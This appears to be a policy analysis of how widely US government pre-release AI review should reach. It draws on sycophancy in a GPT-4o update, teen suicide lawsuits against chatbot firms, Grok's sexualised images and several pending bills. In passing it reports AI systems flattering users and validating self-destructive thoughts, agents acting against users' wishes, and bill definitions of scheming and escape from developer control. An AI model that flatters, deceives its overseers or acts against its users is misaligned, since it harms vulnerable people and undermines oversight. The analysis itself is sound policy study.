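A government tester looking for sycophancy could probably have found it in an afternoon, for example by telling the model that they had stopped taking their psychiatric medicine and felt wonderful, and seeing whether it congratulated them. But a review that applied only to new frontier models would have skipped this update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in less than a year, and a 30-day review of each would have taken 150 days. The company withdrew the sycophantic update in five days. In this case it was probably more useful for OpenAI to add the missing test, as it promised to do,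 than for a government to examine every update. OpenAI also promised to block launches over personality problems, but the promise gives outsiders no way to check that it does.

### The deaths of young chatbot users

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots often imitate celebrities or fictional characters. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had invested heavily in it. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* lists wrongful death and negligence among the claims. A federal judge rejected the company's early argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Psychiatric Times (2026).

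The case never reached a verdict. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, with no admission of liability in the court filings. Garcia's was one of five cases that Character.AI settled.

No government tested Character.AI's chatbots before the public could use them. A review of frontier models might not have covered them even if child safety had been within its scope. The company had about 70 employees in 2025, and people used its app for the characters, not because its models were the most capable. To cover apps like this, a government would have to review more models as well as more harms.

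The main correction also came late. The company added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources, and in late November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, K-12 Dive reported. This was 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after Garcia sued. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, and its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026). The company planned a court-supervised sale by the end of the year and said it would wind down the platform if no sale went through.

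The lawsuits against OpenAI are more relevant to frontier review, because ChatGPT runs on some of the most capable models. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his most self-destructive thoughts and drew him away from his family. According to AEI, a think tank, OpenAI disputes the cause of his death, pointing to problems he already had and to its own safety measures. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and one teenager (Fortune (2025)).

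By October 2026 the disputes had spread beyond individual families. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints filed over two days, eight of them by state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June. A court in San Francisco is coordinating many of the private cases. The new complaints are still allegations, but they show which harms a wider review would have to look for.

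OpenAI had seen some of the warning signs before these deaths. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, it noted that some early testers had used language that suggested an emotional bond with the model, and it called for more study of the effects over longer periods. Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so his parents' complaint is about the kind of model that OpenAI later restored as the more balanced version. A test that only compared each update with the previous version could have missed a fault that both versions shared.

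A tester can easily ask a model about suicide and score its reply, but this would miss some harms. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. One of the October 2026 suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that over three months ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him he could not live a good life. Each reply might have passed a test on its own.

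Reviewers could partly solve this by having another model play the teenager and produce months of conversation in a few hours. They would then see whether the safeguards weakened, but not how months of such conversation change a real teenager, who may sleep less, stop seeing friends and come to trust the chatbot more than anyone else.

Developers have begun to test for some of these harms. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests before a release. It already tested for suicide and self-harm. In difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the test and the definition of a good answer, so the improvement doesn't establish that fewer people are coming to harm. It does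 show that a model's responses to dependence can be measured before release. According to NewsNation's *Google, chatbot start-up to settle teen suicide, self-harm lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI also announced parental controls and work on predicting users' ages. These are product features that a tester with access only to the model would not see.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X found that they could use Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in ordinary photographs. Grok was part of X, so it could post the results publicly under the victim's own picture. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, says people made at least 23,000 sexual images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample of Grok's images over 11 days.

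xAI's public risk framework at the time dealt mainly with malicious uses, such as biological weapons, and with loss of control. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. There had been a clear warning that August, when a reporter at The Verge found that xAI's new video generator, in its "spicy" mode, produced a topless video of a famous singer without a request for nudity.

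An independent tester could have found the problem within minutes, using photographs of consenting adults. Testing whether a model will make sexual images of children is harder, because making them is a crime even if the purpose is to check a safeguard. In November 2025 the British government proposed changing the law to let authorised testers check models for this ability.

However, the EU's Digital Services Act already required X to consider such risks. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under the Act. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". British law imposes a similar duty, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is investigating whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service (SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*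 (2026)).

Grok is therefore weaker evidence for widening the scope of reviews than it first appears. Both laws already had a wide scope, but they left the assessment to X, which left out the chatbot. A government review with a long list of harms would have the same weakness if it relied on companies' own reports.

Regulators' first responses were quick. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened its investigation a week later. Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026) reports that Malaysia restricted access to Grok on the day the investigation opened. X had limited editing of images of real people by 15 January, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* (2026). The European Commission opened a case on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator followed on 3 February.

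Progress has been slow since then. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that explicit images were still on the service. In July, Jess Asato, a British MP, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

By mid-October, nine months after opening its investigation into X, Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that its staff found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography, and that X fixed the problem. Ofcom then set aside its questions about X's specific duties to children and concentrated on illegal content, to help it proceed in a "timely and efficient way". This is a small piece of evidence for the dilution argument,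 because a regulator with several goals dropped some of them to make faster progress on the rest.

Ofcom's powers also had a gap. The Online Safety Act covers chatbot images if users can share them with each other on the service, if they appear in search results, or if they are pornographic. Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. Parliament dealt with part of the problem through criminal law. Since 6 February, it has been a crime in Britain to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent.

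### Which harms a tester can see before release

A pre-release review can catch a harm only if testers can produce it, or a close imitation of it, without the model's future users. For most of the harms in these disputes, testers can do this only in part.

| Harm | What a tester can check before release | What depends on later use |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Replies to users with false beliefs or dangerous plans | How months of agreement affect people |
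| Sexual images of real people | Requests to undress a consenting volunteer | How many people use the feature and where the images spread |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Replies in short and simulated long conversations | How a vulnerable person responds |
| Discrimination in hiring | Scores for applications that differ only in the applicant's name or dialect | The employer's instructions, pass mark and other checks |
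| Loss of jobs | Skill at tasks that people do for pay | Employers' decisions and the creation of other jobs |

A tester can accurately measure a bias in hiring and still not know how much harm it will do. Suppose Heron marks job applications out of 100. The scores form a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, but Heron gives applicants who write in a regional dialect two points fewer than equally good applicants who don't.

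An employer that interviews everyone who scores above 50 would interview 42% of applicants who write in the dialect and 50% of the others. If the cutoff were 70, those figures would be 1.4% and 2.3%. Since 1978, American regulators have, as a rule of thumb, treated a group's success rate as a warning of discrimination if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. The ratio is 0.84 with the lower cutoff, which is acceptable under that rule, but 0.61 with the higher one.

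Both employers use the same model with the same bias. A reviewer could publish the two-point gap, which would help both employers, but could not tell in advance which employer would break the rule. Someone also has to examine the finished hiring system, and the employer or the company that sells it is better placed than the reviewer to do that.

Job losses are a poor subject for a pre-release review even if the forecast is accurate. If the office predicted that Heron would replace 50,000 translators and blocked it, employers could buy a similar model from a competitor and most of the jobs would still disappear. Retraining and unemployment insurance would help the translators whichever model replaced them.

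### Remedies after release and their delays

People who want a narrow review can reply that other institutions handle these harms better. A court can examine how one person used a chatbot over many months, hear the company's defence and award compensation. Safety staff can withdraw a faulty update within days, as OpenAI did. Lawmakers can write rules for a particular product. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a plan for users who mention suicide. None of these measures makes developers wait for approval before releasing every other frontier model, and some cover small companies that a frontier review would miss.

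Under consumer law, a state can often prove that a company misled its customers without having to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. In the October suits, the states mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe without good reason, citing statements such as its age rating of 12 or 13 and over. But a company that makes no promises about safety is harder to sue this way.

The main objection to these remedies is that they arrive late. In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) cites the copyright suit that the New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. By May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 entries in the court's records and was still far from a decision. Wilf-Townsend argues that delay also affects the outcome, because judges hesitate to rule against a practice once a huge industry depends on it. That argument is strongest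 for copyright, where a ruling could threaten the way companies train their models. It is weaker for child safety, because a judge could order better protection for children without endangering the whole industry.

Delay can also leave victims without compensation. Character.AI reported assets of only $50 million to $100 million when it filed for bankruptcy, and a bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. The families who settled earlier avoided that problem, but their cases ended before a court decided what a chatbot company owes a child.

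How much harm a fault does after release depends mostly on how quickly someone corrects it. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in a million each week, and the service has 500 million weekly users. If the company withdraws the model after five days, the fault harms about 360 people. If the correction takes 13 months, as it did after Garcia sued, it harms about 28,000. A test before release is therefore most valuable where the fault is easy to find in advance and companies have been slow to fix it. Grok's images meet both conditions, while the sycophantic update meets only the first because OpenAI reversed it quickly.

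The alternatives Wilf-Townsend suggests include agency rules, clear limits on liability, independent auditors and faster court procedures, but not government approval of models before release. Auditors could test chatbots for self-harm and sexual images without using any of CAISI's 30 days, and a government could require such audits even for apps that are far from the frontier.

Lawsuits can also change what companies do long before a verdict. Character.AI banned open-ended chats for children while families were suing it, and OpenAI announced its parental controls in the months after Raine's parents sued. As with NEPA, a count of final rulings would leave out these changes. But the companies made them only after children had died, and a tester's warning might have led to some of them sooner.

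### Whether neglected harms cost a safety regime public support

There is also a political argument for a wider scope. Many parents have seen a child confide in a chatbot, but most people will never know that a bioweapon was prevented. If a government approves a model that then encourages a teenager's suicide, voters may conclude that the review is worthless, even if its weapons tests were excellent. Officials would then find it harder to defend the money and access those tests need. Vergnolle similarly argues that if European regulators can't enforce the law on sexual images of children, which almost everyone agrees are illegal, people will have little faith in them on more disputed subjects.

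The state lawsuits give some support to the argument that a review that ignored harm to children might lose allies who also care about catastrophic risks. Seven Republican attorneys general and one Democrat sued in October, and harm to children was one of their main concerns. They also complained about AI agents that act against their users' wishes, citing the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of such agents. In these lawsuits, concern about children and concern about loss of control are part of the same political effort.

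There is little evidence so far that a safety institute has lost public support by neglecting these harms. Britain's institute gave up work on bias in 2025, and it is still much better funded than CAISI. A wider scope can also lose support, as when the commerce secretary attacked the American institute's earlier approach as censorship. The political benefit of widening a review therefore depends on which harm a government adds. Tests for sexual images of children would have few opponents in either party, while tests for discrimination would give the next administration a reason to change the review again.

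## Bills that fix the scope of AI review in law

American legislatures have so far passed only narrow laws on frontier models. California and New York regulate the risk of incidents that kill or seriously injure dozens of people or cause $1 billion in damage. In Congress, one bill would also have the government test models for harm to civil liberties and labour markets, while most other proposals cover risks similar to those in California's law. None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

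A list of harms in a statute is harder to change than one officials keep for themselves. The administration can widen its review under the executive order of June 2026 without telling anyone, but under most of these bills it would first need a vote in Congress.

### California's and New York's thresholds

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk in two steps. A model must be at risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

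- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill covered harms that reached a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a lighter version without the ban in December.

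Neither law requires developers to submit a model to the government before release. Developers assess their own models, publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. But lawmakers in Washington have borrowed the laws' definitions for bills that would give the government a larger role.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares six state bills with the European code and other frameworks. All six bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. None is as broad as the European list. CSIS also found that the most demanding bills failed, while those that resembled companies' existing practices became law.

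Strict requirements seem to have caused these bills more trouble than their scope did. SB 1047 covered a short list of harms, much the same as SB 53's, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Unlike SB 53, it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Mandatory outside testing also met fierce opposition, and lawmakers removed it from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

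The widest American bill is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced that September. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced systems and collect data on the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". The term covers:

- loss of control
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will use the system as a weapon
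- a threat to critical infrastructure
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming, in which a system deceives the people who design or operate it
- an attempt at any of these.

Testers can't add a seventh item to this list, but the fourth item is so broad that the list does little to limit the review. That item could include surveillance, monopoly and unemployment, none of which a tester can measure well in an unreleased model. The definition of loss of control is also loose, because it includes any behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions. A chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 would technically qualify.

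A bad test result would have no direct consequence, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that had done badly on every test. The bill has no approval step, although Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, wrote that developers would have to submit their models for "testing and approval". Developers must take part and hand over whatever the department requests, including training data and the model's weights. A developer that refuses may not deploy its system and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day.

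Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the programme a de facto regulatory scheme that was "certain to morph" into active regulation. The bill gives some reason to expect this, because the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. But Congress would have to vote on that system, so its adoption would not be mission creep. The *Review* also notes that the bill provides no new funding, which is more worrying because the department would have to look for damage to labour markets with money that could have gone to weapons tests.

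The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### Child safety in the Illinois bills

In the spring of 2026, Illinois lawmakers considered two competing bills on AI catastrophes. SB 3261 would have made developers publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and created a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. SB 3444 had no child-safety provisions and would have protected developers from some liability. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported SB 3261 and opposed SB 3444, which one of the company's lobbyists called a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

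SB 3261 shows that lawmakers can add child safety to a catastrophe bill without taking much away from the catastrophe provisions. The company would write both the child safety and catastrophe parts of its plan, so no government office would have to divide its testers between pathogens and chatbots. The disadvantage is that a company that writes its own plan can leave out its worst product, as X's risk reports showed in the Grok case.

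Illinois eventually enacted a third bill, SB 315. According to CSIS's comparison, it covers the same kinds of catastrophe as the California and New York laws but also requires third-party evaluation.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in the House. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft dealt mainly with model safety and effects on workers. It would also have renewed a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats and blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Its definition of catastrophic risk used California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

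In July the same sponsors introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which was much shorter than the draft and had no provisions on workers. The bill became narrower before its introduction, although bargaining between lawmakers can also widen a bill.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its list of dangers is almost the same as California's, but it adds help with cyber weapons and counts help with any weapon only if that help is not publicly available. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

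The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk.

This comparison includes all benefits but only catastrophic harms. Suppose Heron has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $5 billion, and its maker expects it to produce $20 billion in benefits. The auditor could accept that. If Heron also helps criminals commit $16 billion in small frauds, the expected harm rises to $21 billion, more than the benefits, but the frauds don't count as a catastrophic risk because no single incident is large enough. An auditor might subtract them from the benefits instead, though the definition is unclear on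 whether that is allowed.

### Proposals from the Senate, Anthropic and advocacy groups

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, have been negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

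The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September, so the list of risks was still uncertain. Semafor reported that Cruz described the subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". If the bill followed that description literally, it would omit cyberattacks, the only risk that brings a model under the executive order.

Anthropic proposed four categories of risk in June 2026: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and the use of AI to speed up AI development (Quartz (2026)). It covered jobs in a separate document on economic policy (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

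In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) lists only three risks for which the government could block a model under the draft: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model's escape from its developer's controls. AI that speeds up AI development is not among them, although a company spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals.

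*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), has a longer list of five risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research, and harmful manipulation, particularly influence operations by foreign states. The regulator could add risks to this list but not remove any of the five.

*Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), instead calls for a mandatory "holistic" evaluation of whether a model is safe to release. Its examples are all catastrophes, such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, but it proposes no list that would limit reviewers to them. A later official could reasonably argue that a model that encourages suicide is not safe to release.

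### Who could stop a release

| Law or proposal | Who could stop a release | Proof required | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody under these laws | – | Enacted |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No official on grounds of danger, but the bill bars deployment by developers that don't take part | Refusal to take part or provide information | In a Senate committee |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee |
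| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | Still under discussion in September | Talks at a standstill in late September |
| Anthropic's June framework | The government | A "significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Proposal |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | The government, through a court | A foreseeable, imminent risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage | Anthropic promised to revise part of it in October |
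| ARI's blueprint | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Proposal |
| Third Way's memo | The government's testing centre or licensed private auditors | A judgment that the model is not safe to release | Proposal |

The table omits the Great American AI Act because the FRONTIER Act has replaced it. Sexton objected that neither bill requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public. Instead, under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it within 72 hours, and the secretary may then suspend all or part of the model's development, release or internal use.

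The secretary could issue a first order, lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A further order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding.

In the June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, these rules would have required the commerce secretary to state the danger in writing and send the order to Congress within three days. But no court could have reviewed a first order while it was in force, except on constitutional grounds. Fable was offline for 19 days, so the episode could have ended before a judge was able to consider it.

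The bill is also meant to stop officials from getting around these rules. Its emergency power would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could therefore not use export controls for that purpose, but it might still be able to use them for a different stated reason, such as foreign policy. The bill would also do little about informal requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6, because it makes unauthorised restrictions unenforceable, and OpenAI complied with that request without anyone trying to enforce it.

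ARI would involve a judge much sooner. An emergency order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Anthropic's leaked bill goes further by requiring the government to persuade a court before it could block a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That seems right, at least for speed, because the Commerce Department stopped Fable in June with a directive and didn't need a judge.

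### How a closed list limits a review

A closed list is the most direct protection against mission creep. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk must come from a model "doing any of the following", and the three items listed do not include bias, political opinions or harm to children. The bill would therefore give an official no basis for suspending a model over its answers about an election.

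However, the list excludes some very large harms. In the previous section's example, a fault seriously harmed one user in a million each week. With 500 million weekly users, that is 500 people a week, ten times the number in the bill's threshold. But the threshold applies to a single incident, and each person was harmed in a separate conversation, so a chatbot could harm thousands of people without posing a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

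A closed list can also omit a catastrophe that nobody anticipated. Anthropic's June framework and ARI both include automated AI research, which the FRONTIER Act does not list. If automated research made models much more dangerous, the secretary would have to wait until one of them posed a listed danger.

In 2025 Dean Ball proposed a compromise in which private bodies would certify frontier developers under government supervision, and developers that joined would get protection from some lawsuits. The bodies could not take other considerations into account, except that lawmakers could include bias if they also protected certified developers from lawsuits over it.

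Under the exception, people who want a wider review have to give something up. A civil rights group would get a test for bias before release, but people whom the model treated unfairly might lose the right to sue its developer. The group would probably accept the trade only if it trusted the test. If the test missed the two-point penalty that Heron gives job applicants for dialect, the rejected applicants could be worse off than with no review.

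### Who may change the list

Lawmakers can also control who may change a review's limits, and in which direction. The bills do this in three different ways:

- The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lets the energy secretary propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but the definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it.
- The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The department can therefore cover fewer models and developers over time but not more.
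- ARI would let its regulator add risks but not remove them.

ARI's rule prevents an administration from quietly dropping a danger it finds inconvenient. It is also the rule most likely to produce mission creep, because a list that can only grow will eventually include risks no longer worth testing. Under the FRONTIER Act's rule, the review could become too narrow. ARI points out that better algorithms may let developers match today's frontier models with less computing power, and the department could not extend the review to such models without a new law.

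### Deadlines and limits on lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for restrictions more than for reviews. It puts 45-day and 90-day limits on orders and requires the secretary to decide within 14 days whether to lift an order when a developer asks. An official who wants to use a safety order to extract promises about something other than safety therefore has less time to do it and must make a new finding every 90 days.

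Short deadlines bias reviews towards dangers that are quick to prove. A team can demonstrate a software attack in an afternoon, but it may need months to find out whether a model helps inexperienced people grow a pathogen, because the best evidence comes from watching them try the steps in a laboratory. ARI's 72-hour limit would be especially hard to meet for pathogen risks, although an order would stay in force while the court considered an extension.

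Fear of lawsuits makes agencies write too much, and the bill limits those lawsuits. Only one trial court, in Washington, could hear challenges to an emergency order, and it could overturn a final order only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The bill lets a developer sue over a restriction that breaks the rules, but it doesn't give outside groups a right to demand a restriction. Because the secretary "may" issue an order but never has to, a group that thought the government had ignored a serious danger would probably lose in court.

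The bill also shields licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes unless the plaintiff proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor with that protection has little reason to pad a report with every conceivable risk. It also has less to lose if it overlooks a real one, though the Commerce Department could revoke its licence.

These limits would still allow some lawsuits. The Commerce Department would have to write regulations on what developers' safety plans must contain, and people affected by the regulations could generally challenge them in court. An outside group might argue that the plans should cover more, but the bill's definition of catastrophic risk would make that difficult.

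### Separate offices and money

A legislature can assign harms outside the review's scope to another office with its own staff and budget. The FRONTIER Act does a version of this by leaving those harms to the states. It would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this restriction. But section 9(c) protects state laws on children's safety, including rules about self-harm, sexual content, age checks and parental controls. States could also keep enforcing general consumer and civil rights laws.

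The bill keeps child safety separate from the work of the people who test for weapons, but it doesn't ensure that anyone else takes it on. A state with no law on chatbots would leave its children unprotected. Few states could afford a laboratory to test models before release, and the bill gives them no money for one. A stronger version would fund a child-safety office separately, so that neither office could take the other's staff.

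### Expiry dates

Expiry dates force lawmakers to decide again whether a review is worthwhile. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and ARI's whole plan would end after nine. The Great American AI Act's block on state laws would have lasted three years. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so its block on state laws would last unless Congress repealed it.

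A useful review that needs renewal could expire because Congress is busy or divided. Companies use the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats to exchange information without breaking antitrust law, but Roll Call reported that political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency were part of the reason a long-term renewal had been held up. Renewal of an AI review could stall in the same way. Lawmakers can also use a renewal to add goals, by refusing to vote for it until they get what they want.

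### Why coalitions add goals

Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a sponsor with fewer has a reason to broaden the bill to win more. Suppose 54 senators support a bill that covers only catastrophes. Extending it to child safety gains nine votes and loses two, which brings the total to 61, and the bill can pass. Extending it to discrimination instead gains five and loses eight, which leaves 51. A sponsor who cares only about bioweapons might sensibly agree to add child safety but not discrimination, even if child safety took up some of the testers' time.

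Hawley and Blumenthal combined concerns that appeal to both parties. In statements that PYMNTS quoted, Hawley cited civil liberties and labour protections alongside national security, and Blumenthal wanted a federal body "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. But this wide range of concerns had not been enough to pass their bill, which was still in committee more than a year after they introduced it.

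Some supporters of a wider law have accepted a federal law about catastrophes, as long as states kept the power to deal with other harms. In September 2026 a coalition asked Senate leaders in a letter for government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and protection for stronger state laws. According to ARI (2026), the signatories included Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, the Institute for Family Studies and Consumer Reports. The letter described rules on children's chatbots as worthwhile but left them out of the coalition's minimum demands.

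Blocking state laws makes the choice of scope much more contentious. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the Great American AI Act's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the bill because it would block state laws. He argued that states had already done far more for child safety and consumers. A narrow federal bill that stopped states from acting on everything else would leave a gap in the law for any harm its review omitted. The FRONTIER Act answers part of this objection by preserving state laws that protect children.

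The Senate talks show that child safety can also compete with catastrophic risk for lawmakers' time. Stan reported that Cruz cancelled a committee session on the AI bill before the August recess to concentrate on child-safety legislation. By late September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Keeping the two subjects in separate bills means testers don't have to choose between them, but Congress may still have to make that choice.

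A Senate deal faced bigger obstacles than the list of harms. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put a deal on hold. President Trump also remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Adding child safety to the list might win some Senate votes, but it would not settle any of these disputes.

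## Whether AI review would follow the path of environmental review

Critics of AI regulation cited NEPA as a warning two years before the US government held back a model. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) called the environmental movement of the 1970s a reasonable upper bound on what campaigners for AI safety could achieve. That movement won unusually powerful laws that restrained even the federal government. Tabarrok thinks those laws now do serious environmental damage, because NEPA slows the construction of solar and wind farms that would replace fossil fuels.

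### Tabarrok's argument and the replies

Tabarrok's explanation is that politicians answer to voters at the next election and to well-organised groups, and have little reason to protect people in other countries or later decades. The organised groups therefore win exemptions from laws that apply in full to everyone else. Tabarrok says that NEPA has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail. A law against AI catastrophes would similarly end up protecting copyright holders and threatened professions, while governments kept building military AI.

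Tabarrok's best evidence comes from a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." In 2025 Blumenthal co-sponsored the bill that would have models tested for damage to labour markets as well as weapons risks.

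The claim about exemptions is weaker. Congress excused some oil and gas wells from detailed review in 2005, but the Energy Department has also excused small solar installations since 2011. New highways in Bennon and Wilson's sample spent more than nine years under study.

Tabarrok also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter called tlevin objected that it left out successful regulations, such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Tabarrok would have to show that AI policy resembles NEPA more than it resembles these. The two bans are a better guide than NEPA to a review with a short list of dangers, because they restrict something specific, while NEPA requires a study of everything significant. But any pre-release review resembles NEPA in one important way, because someone has to finish it before a project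 can go ahead.

Another reply was that safety campaigners can't choose a world without regulation, because other groups will push for bad rules anyway. A commenter called Mjreard argued that if the campaigners stay out, the rules will lack their best ideas. Tabarrok conceded part of this but answered that even careful advocacy spreads a fear of AI that others can use to justify bad policies.

The June 2026 restrictions only partly fit Tabarrok's prediction. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, mocked safety advocates who had asked for restrictions for years and then complained, "no! Not like that!" The restrictions were improvised and opaque, but they concerned cyberattacks, which the advocates had warned about, not jobs or copyright.

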